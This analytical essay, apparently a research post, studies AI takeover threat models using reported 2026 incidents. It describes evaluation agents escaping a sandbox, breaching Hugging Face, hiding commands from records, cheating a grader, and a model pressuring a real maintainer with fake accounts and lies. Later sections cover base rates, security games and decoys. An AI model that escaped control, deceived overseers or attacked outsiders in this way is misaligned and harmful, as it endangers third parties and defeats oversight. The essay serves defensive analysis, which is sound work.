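On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a *port sweep*, in which a program tries many connections on a network to see which ones respond. Responders traced the sweep to the evaluation and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way to move through the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

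The agents controlled Artifactory for another eight days and used it so heavily that it crashed late on July 4. During the recovery, responders found an account and programs that the agents had added, and realized that someone had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline on July 5 and revoked the agents' credentials. On July 5 and 6, it blocked the routes they had used, and it reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer. It resumed cyber evaluations on July 7.

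Just after midnight on July 8, agents reached the internet through Artifactory again. By that afternoon they had a new message board, and two days later one of them found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the board. On July 11, agents got Hugging Face's data-processing software to expose secrets and then to run their commands. Less than 13 hours after first running code on one part of the system, they had administrator control over several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of source code before Hugging Face cut them off on July 13.

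The damage to Hugging Face's customers was small. According to the company's summary, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to relate to ExploitGym and a similar test (reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intruder. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate real security signals from "daily noise", and connecting several signals revealed the break-in. When Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, it knew that an AI had carried it out but not which one. It suggested that the AI was a hosted model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards, or a freely available model without any. It also reported the incident to law enforcement.

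OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving Artifactory. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and had gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's cloud systems. One agent exploited the program in its assigned task and captured the flag three minutes before the shutdown began.

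While investigating on July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face logins among the agents' stored files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because an intruder had taken them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible for the intrusion. About eight weeks had passed since OpenAI staff first saw agents using the message board.

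### Why nobody stopped the agents sooner

On June 27, responders traced the port sweep to ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can hack. This correctly identified who had set off the alarm, but the responders knew that the agents were still moving through a network they had no permission to explore. They could easily have thought the alarm was fully explained, because agents in ExploitGym often do things that look like an attack.

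Pressure to finish the tests may have made the explanation more attractive. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a *New York Times* report that two unnamed OpenAI employees had warned top executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The employees said executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

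One team at OpenAI saw the message board in May, and responders identified it again in June. But OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the board or what it meant when they dealt with the compromise in early July. So they fixed a broken storage service without asking what hundreds of agents might do next if they could talk to each other.

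*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, reports that several layers of Hugging Face's security produced signals during the attack. But the alerts didn't receive a high enough priority, and nobody connected them in time. The agents sent their commands and stolen data through ordinary public websites, which seldom look suspicious, and they encoded much of the traffic. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face later recovered by decoding. Most of the break-in also took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alarms to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that they didn't always do so before.

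The number of actions made the clues harder to put together. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600, most of which failed. In a passage quoted by skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company describes the successful path as "hidden inside the noise" of the failures. Hugging Face's own staff could not have seen all of these actions, because the total includes the agents' earlier steps on other organizations' systems. By noze's daily figures, 4,914 of the actions took place on July 9 and 10, before agents had broken in, and about 12,700 over the next three days.

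Investigators need help to read so many records. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. It then used a freely available model on its own machines and finished in hours what would normally take days.

In the simple model, every failed probe adds the same risk, but here each extra failure made it harder to pick out the actions that mattered. Thousands of failures also make it obvious that something is happening, so a large volume of activity can hide the successful path much better than it can hide the attacker's presence. OpenAI discovered the takeover of Artifactory because the agents' heavy use had crashed it.

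### When most alarms are false

Even a good alarm system will mostly raise false alarms if real attacks are rare. Statisticians call this the *base-rate problem*. Suppose a company runs 10,000 evaluations a year, and agents try to escape in ten of them. Its detector flags 90% of the runs with an escape attempt and only 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag nine of the ten attempts and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless runs, so only about one alarm in twelve will be real. A responder who dismissed every alarm would be right 92% of the time but would miss every escape attempt.

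The table compares some ways of improving this hypothetical detector.

| Detector | Attempts flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 of 10 | 100 | 8% |
| Flags every attempt | 10 of 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Raises a tenth as many false alarms | 9 of 10 | 10 | 47% |
| Two detectors, both of which must flag a run | About 8 of 10 | 1 | 89% |

Reducing false alarms makes an alarm much more believable, whereas flagging every attempt barely helps. The last row shows why connecting signals from different systems, as Hugging Face's monitoring eventually did, is so useful. Each detector is as unreliable as the original, but if their false alarms are independent, the two rarely raise one at the same time. If a routine software update sets off both detectors, the second one adds little. An attacker also needs to avoid only one of the detectors to prevent a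 combined alarm.

False alarms also lower the effective alarm rate, because staff spend time investigating them. If staff can look into only 20 of the original detector's 109 alarms and choose them at random, they will investigate, on average, fewer than two of the ten attempts, even though the detector flagged nine.

The base-rate problem fits Hugging Face's difficulties better than OpenAI's. The alarm on June 27 was real, and responders correctly identified its source but misjudged how much the alarm mattered.

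Attempts were also no longer rare. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments that began in July, and that about 1,200 of these agents joined the main message board. Those 1,200 sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If one run in twenty contains an escape attempt, about 83% of the original detector's alarms are real. Staff who learned from earlier, better-behaved models that alarms are usually false would keep dismissing them even after most were real.

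### What being noticed cost the agents

In the simple model, somebody either stops the attacker for good or lets it carry on as before. The real responses often fell between these two.

The agents apparently lost nothing after the sighting in May or the alarm in June. In July they lost their credentials, their message board and one route through Artifactory, but they found replacements within three days. OpenAI had closed the gap and then restarted evaluations with models that were still inclined to look for other gaps.

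OpenAI's training had encouraged that habit. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original found a flaw that gave it access, copied the program and received a reward. Such rewards can make a model more likely to repeat the behavior, and OpenAI found that probing outside the permitted area increased during one of the training runs that produced the research model. By Willison's account, that model's training began on June 11, about two weeks after staff had seen the message board, and the model could benefit from messages that earlier models had left there. An attacker that goes unpunished after a probe can try again, and it may also leave knowledge for a successor.

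Hugging Face's response was more effective, but only on its own network. It fixed the flaws through which the agents had entered, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked their credentials, which ended the attack there. Agents continued to attack OpenAI's systems. On July 19, agents using a different unreleased model, which hadn't taken part in the earlier attack, found keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and that the cleanup hadn't removed. They used these keys to regain administrator control.

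OpenAI acted decisively only after the alarm on July 19. Early on July 20, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut down 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym entirely and cut the research sandboxes off from Artifactory. By July 23, it had reportedly shut down every job that used the family of research models and locked away the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the research model and of others derived from it. On July 29, it shut down one more version, which it had initially overlooked.

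According to SecurityWeek, the incident was also one reason OpenAI paused for two weeks some training of other models due for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold.

OpenAI also changed what its staff should do when they aren't sure an alarm is real. For the most serious alarms, they now have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. On June 27, the evaluation had continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it.

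The new monitoring includes AI models that read an agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI tested it by replaying the records of the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in this replay the monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but the test was easy because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it built the system. An incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

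Even a quick response can fail if responders can't stop the agent. In the Tom's Hardware article *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, David Robinson, who left OpenAI after more than three years, cites an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. He argues that the company fixes safety problems only after they appear.

### What the agents were looking for

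Hugging Face believed that the intruder wanted to steal the answers to its test. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' messages and reasoning that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated grader worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to produce the correct flags anyway. But they believed that the grader would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained by cheating.

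As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. Instead, hundreds of them broke into a company to get past a defense that didn't exist, and exposed themselves by doing so. Defenders can't count on such mistakes, but the case shows that ignorance can lead an attacker to take far more risk than necessary.

The agents tried to deceive the grader, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, and they had no plan for taking power. Some developed a way to run one command while the record showed another. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 records. OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use, but the investigators report altered results in the records they received. All the cases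 they found were small tests, but they can't rule out others that were harder to spot, because they had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI models to read the records.

An AI that wanted to take over would have a much stronger reason to use such tricks against people. It might also avoid crashing a server or sending tens of thousands of messages. OpenAI's staff probably had more and clearer warnings than they would get from an equally capable attacker trying to hide.

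### Does a hostile AI also get only one try?

Yudkowsky argues that people may get only one try at making a superintelligence safe, because they won't survive a failure. A *scheming* AI, which pretends to share its developers' goals until it has a chance to pursue its own, may be in a similar position. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed such "first critical tries" in a 2024 essay. If a scheming AI attempts a takeover and fails, it reveals what it wants. Its developers can delete or retrain it, look for the same goals in related models and warn other companies. The AI therefore has a reason to wait until it is very confident of success, which gives people more time to discover what it wants.

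The argument depends on people understanding what they have seen, but Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators for METR, worried in August 2026 that they may not. People may mistake a hostile AI's probes for crime, an accident or a fault in a test, and they may ignore a warning even if they interpret it correctly.

Something close to each of these happened over the summer. Hugging Face treated the break-in as a police matter. The loss of Artifactory on July 4 first looked like an outage. Responders attributed the port sweep to a test, and OpenAI describes no action after the sighting in May. None of these agents was scheming to take over, but a scheming AI that behaved the same way in June would have received the same response.

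The formula from the simple model shows how much the AI could gain when people explain away its failures. Suppose each takeover attempt has a 30% chance of success. If failure always exposes the AI, its overall chance is also 30%. If people explain away half of its failures and let it try again, its chance rises to 46%, and if they explain away four in five, it rises to 68%. These figures overstate the AI's chances if defenders fix something after each failure, as OpenAI did in July, even when they misunderstand the cause.

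It is also hard to imagine people explaining away an open attempt to seize power, but they are much more likely to explain away the early stages of a long plan. The five-stage plan described earlier, in which each stage succeeds half the time, has a 3% chance of success. If people explain away every failure in the first four stages, the AI can repeat each one until it works, and its overall chance rises to 50%. Carlsmith's argument still applies to the fifth stage, but by then the AI has practiced the first four on the real target.

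Copies of the same model complicate the idea of a first try even further. On the OpenAI message board, some agents took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the other agents information. Others recruited volunteers that had little of their computing budget left. An attacker made up of many copies can lose some and keep going, as long as nobody connects the lost copies with the rest.

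When OpenAI finally made that connection, it shut down the whole family of models, including versions that may have done nothing wrong. An AI therefore loses much more if investigators trace a probe to the model behind it than if they only remove the copy that made it. In July, investigators made the connection because two companies compared the credentials they had found. Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account in its own investigation. The agents left these traces by working across several organizations, and a takeover would probably require that too.

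Misidentifying the source of a probe could also be dangerous. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. If investigators blamed a foreign government for a hostile AI's probes, they might retaliate against that government while the AI kept searching.

If developers shut down the models they catch and keep the rest, they will keep any that were better at avoiding notice. Detailed accounts of the incident are also now public, which helps other companies prepare. But a future model could learn from them which alarms people acted on and which they dismissed, without making any probes itself.

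## How can defenders make gaps harder to find?

An attacker that has studied a defender's past mistakes gains only if the defender repeats them. Defenders can make gaps harder to find by changing their defenses unpredictably, keeping some of them secret or planting false gaps. They can also search their own systems for gaps and close them before an attacker finds them.

### Guarding at random

Computer scientists study unpredictable defenses with *security games*. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu, 2016) describes a defender who has too few guards to cover every target and may assign them at random, and an attacker who picks one target. The attacker may watch long enough to learn how often each target is guarded, but it doesn't know where the guards are on the day it attacks. Los Angeles International Airport has used such models to place checkpoints, and the US Coast Guard has used them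 to plan port patrols.

Suppose one guard protects three equally valuable warehouses and rolls a die each morning to decide which one to guard. A thief who knows about the die but not today's roll can only guess, and he succeeds two times in three. If the guard followed a fixed schedule instead, a thief who had learned it would succeed every time.

A thief who gets one unseen look at a single warehouse is also certain to succeed. If the guard isn't there, he robs that warehouse, and if the guard is there, he robs another. But suppose the look gets him caught with probability q, which ends the attempt. His chance of success is then 1 − q, which is better than the 2/3 he has without looking only if q is below 1/3. The defender can therefore make looking a mistake by catching more than a third of the thieves who look.

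The same calculation gives different limits for other numbers of targets and guards.

| Targets and guards | Success without looking | Success after one unseen look | Looking pays if the risk of getting caught is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 targets, 1 guard | 90% | 100% | 10% |
| 3 targets, 1 guard | 67% | 100% | 33% |
| 3 targets, 2 guards | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| 20 targets, 19 guards | 5% | 10% | 50% |

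An attacker that would probably succeed without probing the defenses first has little reason to risk being detected by doing so. When gaps are rare, one probe can double its chance of success, so it should accept a much higher risk of detection. Defenders who have closed most of their gaps should therefore expect a determined attacker to probe more boldly, which gives their alarms more chances to detect it.

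The thief's information can also go out of date. If there is a 50% chance that the guard rolls again between the look and the theft, a thief who looks without being seen succeeds 83% of the time instead of 100%, and looking helps only if q is below 1/5. If the guard always rolls again, looking doesn't help the thief.

A superintelligence can't predict the roll of a fair die any better than the thief can. It might still learn the result, for instance by reading the message that tells the guard where to go. Defenders can reduce this risk by rolling as late as possible and sharing the result with as few people and machines as possible.

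### When part of the plan leaks

Defenders often don't know whether an attacker has watched them. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) show in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that defenders often lose nothing by assuming that it has. This holds if a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just some of them. In that case, the defender's best plan against an attacker that has learned the guarding frequencies is also an equilibrium plan against one that hasn't.

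This result can fail when the attacker can hit several targets at once. Korzhyk and colleagues simulated such games and found that the two plans differed fairly often. A hostile AI with many copies would be this kind of attacker, so defenders would have more reason to find out how much it had observed.

The defender does worse if the attacker learns something about today's draw. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four targets and two guards. An attack on target 1 or 2 scores +1 for the defender if the target is guarded and −2 if not, while an attack on target 3 or 4 scores +2 if guarded and −1 if not. Without a leak, the defender should guard targets 1 and 2 two-thirds of the time each, and targets 3 and 4 one-third of the time each. Its average score is then zero, whichever target the attacker picks.

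Now suppose the attacker can always see whether target 1 has a guard. The defender's score depends on which targets it guards *together*.

| Defender's plan | Average score with the leak |
|---|---|
| Guard 1 and 2 together two-thirds of the time, and 3 and 4 together otherwise | −1.33 |
| Keep the same frequencies but mix all six possible pairs | −0.89 |
| Always guard 1, adding 2 five times in nine, 3 twice in nine and 4 twice in nine | −0.33 |

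Under the first plan, an attacker who sees target 1 can work out where both guards are. If the defender mixes the pairs, seeing one target reveals less about the others. The best plan always guards target 1, so the attacker learns nothing by looking at it. But this plan requires the defender to know which target the attacker can see.

Xu and colleagues also simulated games with 20 targets and 10 guards. Planning for a leak reduced the loss it caused by roughly half, or by about a third when payoffs were based on data from the Los Angeles airport. Leaks did more damage when the attacker could choose which target to observe. The best plan is hard to compute in large games, but when any target might leak, the defender could do almost as well with a simple method that shuffles the order of the targets before each draw.

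How much the attacker's knowledge matters also depends on the layout of the network. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) models an intruder who is already inside and a defender who can place a few detectors. In one small example, an intruder reaches the goal 80% of the time by either of two short paths and 35% of the time by a longer one, and the defender can protect one of four points along these paths. An intruder who knows which point is protected can go around it and still succeed 80% of the time, while one who doesn't know succeeds 60% of the time, averaged over the four points.

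Kouam and Rass don't let their defender randomize, because they think organizations often find that difficult. In this example, randomizing would help a great deal. If the defender tossed a coin to decide which short path to protect, an intruder who couldn't see the result would succeed at most 40% of the time.

They also tested their method on maps of possible attacks on real systems. In a mobile warehouse robot, most routes ran through a few bottlenecks, and the best places for detectors were the same whatever the intruder knew. In Unguard, a deliberately insecure practice application with four largely separate lines of attack, the best places depended on what the intruder knew. With five detectors, the intruder succeeded 9% of the time against the best placement and 27.5% against a defender who guarded the shortest paths. These figures assume detectors never miss an intruder who passes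 them. The results suggest that hiding a defense helps most when there are many routes, which is also when the weakest-link argument is most persuasive.

### Decoys

Decoys make an attacker less sure that any apparent gap is real. Suppose eight in ten apparent gaps are real, and each failed probe has a one in ten chance of getting the attacker stopped. By the formula from the simple model, the attacker succeeds 98% of the time. Now suppose the defender plants one identical-looking decoy for every apparent gap, and touching a decoy always gets the attacker stopped. Only four in ten apparent gaps are now real, and the attacker's chance of success falls to 44% without the defender closing any gaps.

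Decoys also reduce the base-rate problem. Employees have no reason to log in to a fake server or use a password that exists only as bait, so a decoy's alarms are seldom false. Staff should find them easier to take seriously than alarms from a detector that also reacts to ordinary work.

Decoys are hard to make convincing. A real server has years of untidy files and regular traffic from people doing their jobs, and a superintelligence might notice that a decoy's history is too short or too neat. A defender could use AI to invent a better history, but then a weaker AI would have to fool a stronger one. Even so, examining an apparent gap more closely usually requires another probe, so the attacker may leave some real gaps alone because it can't safely check them.

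Early tests on AI agents went well for defenders, but they relied partly on language models following planted instructions, a weakness that may not last. In late 2024, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese described decoy services with hidden text that redirects an attacking language model, and reported that these defeated more than 95% of automated attacks. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported in 2025 that its decoy servers had received more than eight million attempted attacks during about three months on the open internet. The researchers planted instructions for language models and measured how quickly visitors responded, and so identified eight visitors that may have been AI agents.

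Both projects exploited language models' tendency to follow instructions they come across while working. A superhuman attacker would probably ignore such instructions, but it might still mistake a realistic decoy for a gap. The tests provide little evidence about whether it would.

A defender can also bluff about its defenses. Kouam and Rass analyze a defender who leaks misleading signs of where its detectors are, and show mathematically that exploiting an intruder's false beliefs can lower the intruder's chance of success. They didn't test this on AI agents. In an accidental example, a false belief about how OpenAI checked for cheating led its agents to break into Hugging Face. The break-in exposed the agents but also harmed another company, so a bluff may move the danger to someone else.

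### What to keep secret

Decoys and random patrols require secrecy. Hall, Mundahl and Park note in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* that the computer security community has argued for decades against relying on hiding how a system works. Soldiers, however, have long hidden their positions from the enemy.

Peter Swire, a law professor and former White House privacy official, tried to reconcile these views in a 2004 article. According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he asks how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. The answers give four cases, and the table adds some examples.

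| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | *Public domain:* a bank's street address | *Open source:* the design of an encryption method that experts can check |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | *Military:* the location of a hidden trap | *Information sharing:* a warning about a flaw that many companies need to fix |

Swire argues that secrecy works best against a first attack. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may fall in, but anyone who sees the fall can warn others to walk around the pit. If the defender fills in old pits and digs new ones between attacks, every attack is like the first. The warehouse guard gets the same advantage by rolling the die each morning.

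A hidden camera can stay secret for longer than a pit, because an intruder who falls into a pit knows it is there, while one who is filmed may leave without learning about the camera. Swire therefore considers surveillance a much stronger case for secrecy than most other computer defenses. Galinkin and colleagues' simulation supports this, since attackers did much worse when they couldn't see how many alerts they had set off. But acting on what the camera shows may reveal it, so a defender has to choose between cutting off an intruder at once to limit the damage and waiting to keep the camera secret.

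In computing, attackers can often try again with little effort, so they soon learn where the hidden defenses are. Swire gives firewalls, mass-market software and encryption as examples. Dave Aitel, a security specialist, went further in a mailing-list exchange with Swire, arguing that an attacker can run any program as often as needed. Swire replied, as quoted in Aitel (2004), that this isn't true of a program running on someone else's computer if the attacker lacks continuous access to it. Aitel's point applies to an AI that rehearses on its own copy of WordPress, and Swire's to the same AI facing a laboratory's live network.

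Swire's model doesn't give an exact forecast, because it depends on how much attackers learn from each attempt. In a comment on security expert Adam Shostack's blog, Swire agreed that this is often hard to estimate. A hostile AI could learn a great deal from each attempt. Its copies could share what they learned, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board, and a defender's trick that caught one copy might never work again. But if the copies have to contact the real target, and a failed attempt exposes all of them, learning this way is risky.

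A defender should assume that a superintelligence knows the design of any product it can buy or download, and should publish that design if outside experts could improve it. The defender would do better to keep the day's guard positions, decoy locations and choice of what to monitor secret, because outsiders can do little to improve them and an attacker could use them immediately.

### Searching before the attacker does

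A hidden gap is still open, so defenders do better to find it and close it. They can search copies of their software as safely as attackers can, and they can read their own private code and settings. They can log in as any employee, test a live alarm without risking arrest, and ask an engineer why a sensor is disconnected. The AI Security Institute used this sort of access when it found a hidden route through its own cloud platform.

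But a defender also has to fix the gaps it finds. In an earlier example, closing nine in ten gaps cut the attacker's chance of success from 50% to 9%. If the defender finds nine in ten but closes only half of those before the attack, the chance falls only to 36%. The backlog of unfixed flaws from Anthropic's Project Glasswing suggests that many defenders may now be held back by fixing flaws rather than by finding them.

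Publicizing a flaw before people can fix it may help attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on flaws disclosed in full with attacks on those disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure sped up the spread of attacks and increased the risk of a first attack after the report. Keeping the details private until a fix is ready avoids some of this risk, but attackers can still study the fix to find the flaw.

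A defender's search also helps only if it finds the same flaws the attacker would. Two studies from 2017 suggest that separate searches by humans didn't overlap much. Ablon and Bogart, of RAND, examined more than 200 flaws that their finders had kept secret, and estimated that other people discover and publish about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied a different set of more than 4,000 flaws and estimated that at least two parties independently find 15% to 20% of them within a year. Echo's test of three AI models also showed little overlap.

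These figures don't measure how much the flaws found by a superhuman attacker and a determined defender would overlap. RAND counted only flaws that became public, so it missed any that a second party also found but kept secret. None of the searches was close to complete, and more thorough searches would probably overlap more, just as two people who read a whole book carefully will notice more of the same errors than two who each read a tenth of it.

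### When both sides search more

Cheap AI lets both attackers and defenders search more. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask which side gains when both invest more. They expect further investment to favor attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high, a pattern they call *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a country building a wall along its border. An invader can go around a wall that covers only half the border, so the second half is worth far more than the first. In 1940, Germany invaded France through Belgium, where France hadn't extended its Maginot Line fortifications, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defenders would plausibly have done better if both sides had spent twice as much.

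An article in War on the Rocks, an online publication about national security, applies the same reasoning to software. When both sides start finding more flaws, the defender has missed most of those the attacker finds. Eventually, the defender finds every flaw that anyone can find, so the attacker has none to exploit.

A simple calculation, which isn't Garfinkel and Dafoe's own, shows how long "eventually" may take. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds the same share of them, and the defender immediately fixes every flaw it finds.

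| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker finds, on average | Chance that there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

More searching by both sides starts to reduce the number of gaps once each side finds half the flaws. But an attacker that needs only one gap will almost certainly still have one when the defender has found 90% of the flaws. The weakest-link argument applies to this program until the defender has found very nearly all of them. If human searches overlap by only 15% or 20%, more searching by both sides probably still helps the attacker.

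The calculation leaves out two advantages the attacker may have. Developers keep adding code that contains new flaws, so the supply of flaws may never run out. OpenAI's October search of the Linux kernel found far more working attacks than its July search, which gives no sign that today's AI is running out of flaws to find. A superhuman attacker might also recognize kinds of flaws that the defender's AI can't. If five of the hundred flaws are of that kind, the defender will miss all five no matter how many times it repeats its search.

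Defenders can search for flaws first. If they find 99% of them before the arrival of an attacker that can find only half, the attacker is left with an average of 0.5 flaws instead of 25. Defenders can also replace old code with simpler programs that have fewer places where flaws can occur, and in some cases prove mathematically that a program has no flaws of a particular type.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, believes that computer security will ultimately favor defenders strongly. In July 2025 he responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a misaligned AI eventually kills nearly everyone. He objected that in the scenario the leading AI becomes enormously more capable while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. He thinks progress as fast as the scenario assumes would be enough to give defenders the advantage.

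Buterin's objection is strong against scenarios where only the attacker has new technology. It is weaker if the leading AI is far ahead, because defenders need time to build and install fixes with better tools, and the attacker only has to strike before they finish. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the government also trusts the hostile AI and gives it great influence over the government's defenses. That AI could learn which routes are defended without having to search, and could report that it had found no gaps. For his argument to work, defenders need access to other AI systems that are nearly as capable as the hostile AI and don't share its goals.

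## Is the search harder outside computer networks?

Most of the evidence so far comes from computer networks, where an attacker can practice on private copies of much of the software it will meet. A takeover would probably also have to get past people, buildings, laboratories and armed forces. The table compares the search for a gap across these targets.

| | People | Physical and biological safeguards | Hidden nuclear forces |
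|---|---|---|---|
| Can the attacker copy the target? | It can practice on similar people | It can copy a building but not its guards | Hardly at all |
| How long does one trial take? | Minutes to weeks | Days to months | Months or years of tracking, then a single strike |
| What trace does a trial leave? | A witness, and often a written record | Sightings, camera footage and purchase records | Little from distant sensors, but nobody can miss a strike |
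| Can the attacker tell that it worked? | Usually, although people can pretend to agree | Sometimes only on the day of the attack | Only when nobody strikes back |

### Pressure on a real maintainer

In July 2026, AI agents taking one of AISI's hacking tests targeted real people. The agents were supposed to attack a simulated network, but AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs between July 25 and 28. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted outside the test's limits in nine of its 43 runs.

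*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes the most serious case. Mythos 5 noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a website where developers share code. The model searched GitHub for the project it thought the machine downloaded software from. It chose one whose developers had nothing to do with the test, and proposed a change containing hidden malicious code. The change needed approval from the project's *maintainer*, the person who decides what goes into the software.

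Sinan Can Demir, a student looking for projects to add to his résumé, spotted the malicious code and posted a public warning. The agent insisted that its code was harmless. It also created a second account, where it posed as an engineer in Germany, agreed with the first account and pressed the maintainer to accept the change. Demir told Reuters, in an interview that appears in NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He checked his findings with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by them, and the maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons".

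This one attempt on the maintainer took 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). It left behind a public argument, fake accounts and deceptive emails, whereas no outsider could have seen OpenAI's agents searching their own copy of Linux. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* adds that GitHub suspended one of the agent's accounts and the agent appealed.

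Demir and the maintainer closed the route, but they didn't stop the attacker. Demir thought he had caught a human hacker, and the agent considered continuing under a new identity. The agent needed fake people to put pressure on a real person, and it got around GitHub's restrictions to create them by using Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Its use of Tor exposed it to AISI, whose security monitoring flagged data leaving through the network on the morning of July 28. Staff ended all the runs within an hour.

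AISI says the margin between failure and success was "narrow" in several cases because the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. AISI has also been checking whether it missed similar behavior before, and had scanned about 40,000 records of earlier tests by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Attacking the wrong person

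Even if the maintainer had accepted the code, the agent would have been no closer to its goal, because the project had no connection to the test network. SC Media reports that the developer's email address had seemed to confirm a connection, because it used an internet domain that also appeared in the test network's records. The agent spent 34 hours on this route and exposed itself in the process.

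Mythos 5 also claimed that the people it was targeting were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the attack in a simulation to find out why. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, although when asked directly it usually acknowledged that the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

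Some of its reasons were poor. For example, it often decided that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants have these files too.

MIRI expects a more intelligent AI to notice contradictions of this kind. Mythos 5 could often give the right answer when asked, so it may have failed because of how its training carried over to long tasks rather than because it couldn't interpret the evidence. A hostile superintelligence would not need to persuade itself that its victims weren't real. But it could still pick the wrong person, as Mythos 5 did, if it had only a few clues and no safe way to check them.

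### A persuader that people seldom refuse

Mythos 5 failed partly because it couldn't convince Demir. A better persuader would be refused less often, so fewer people would have a reason to report it.

AI is already very persuasive in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the political issues, researched them in advance and could win cash prizes. Half the conversations lasted 14 minutes or less. Among people who initially opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

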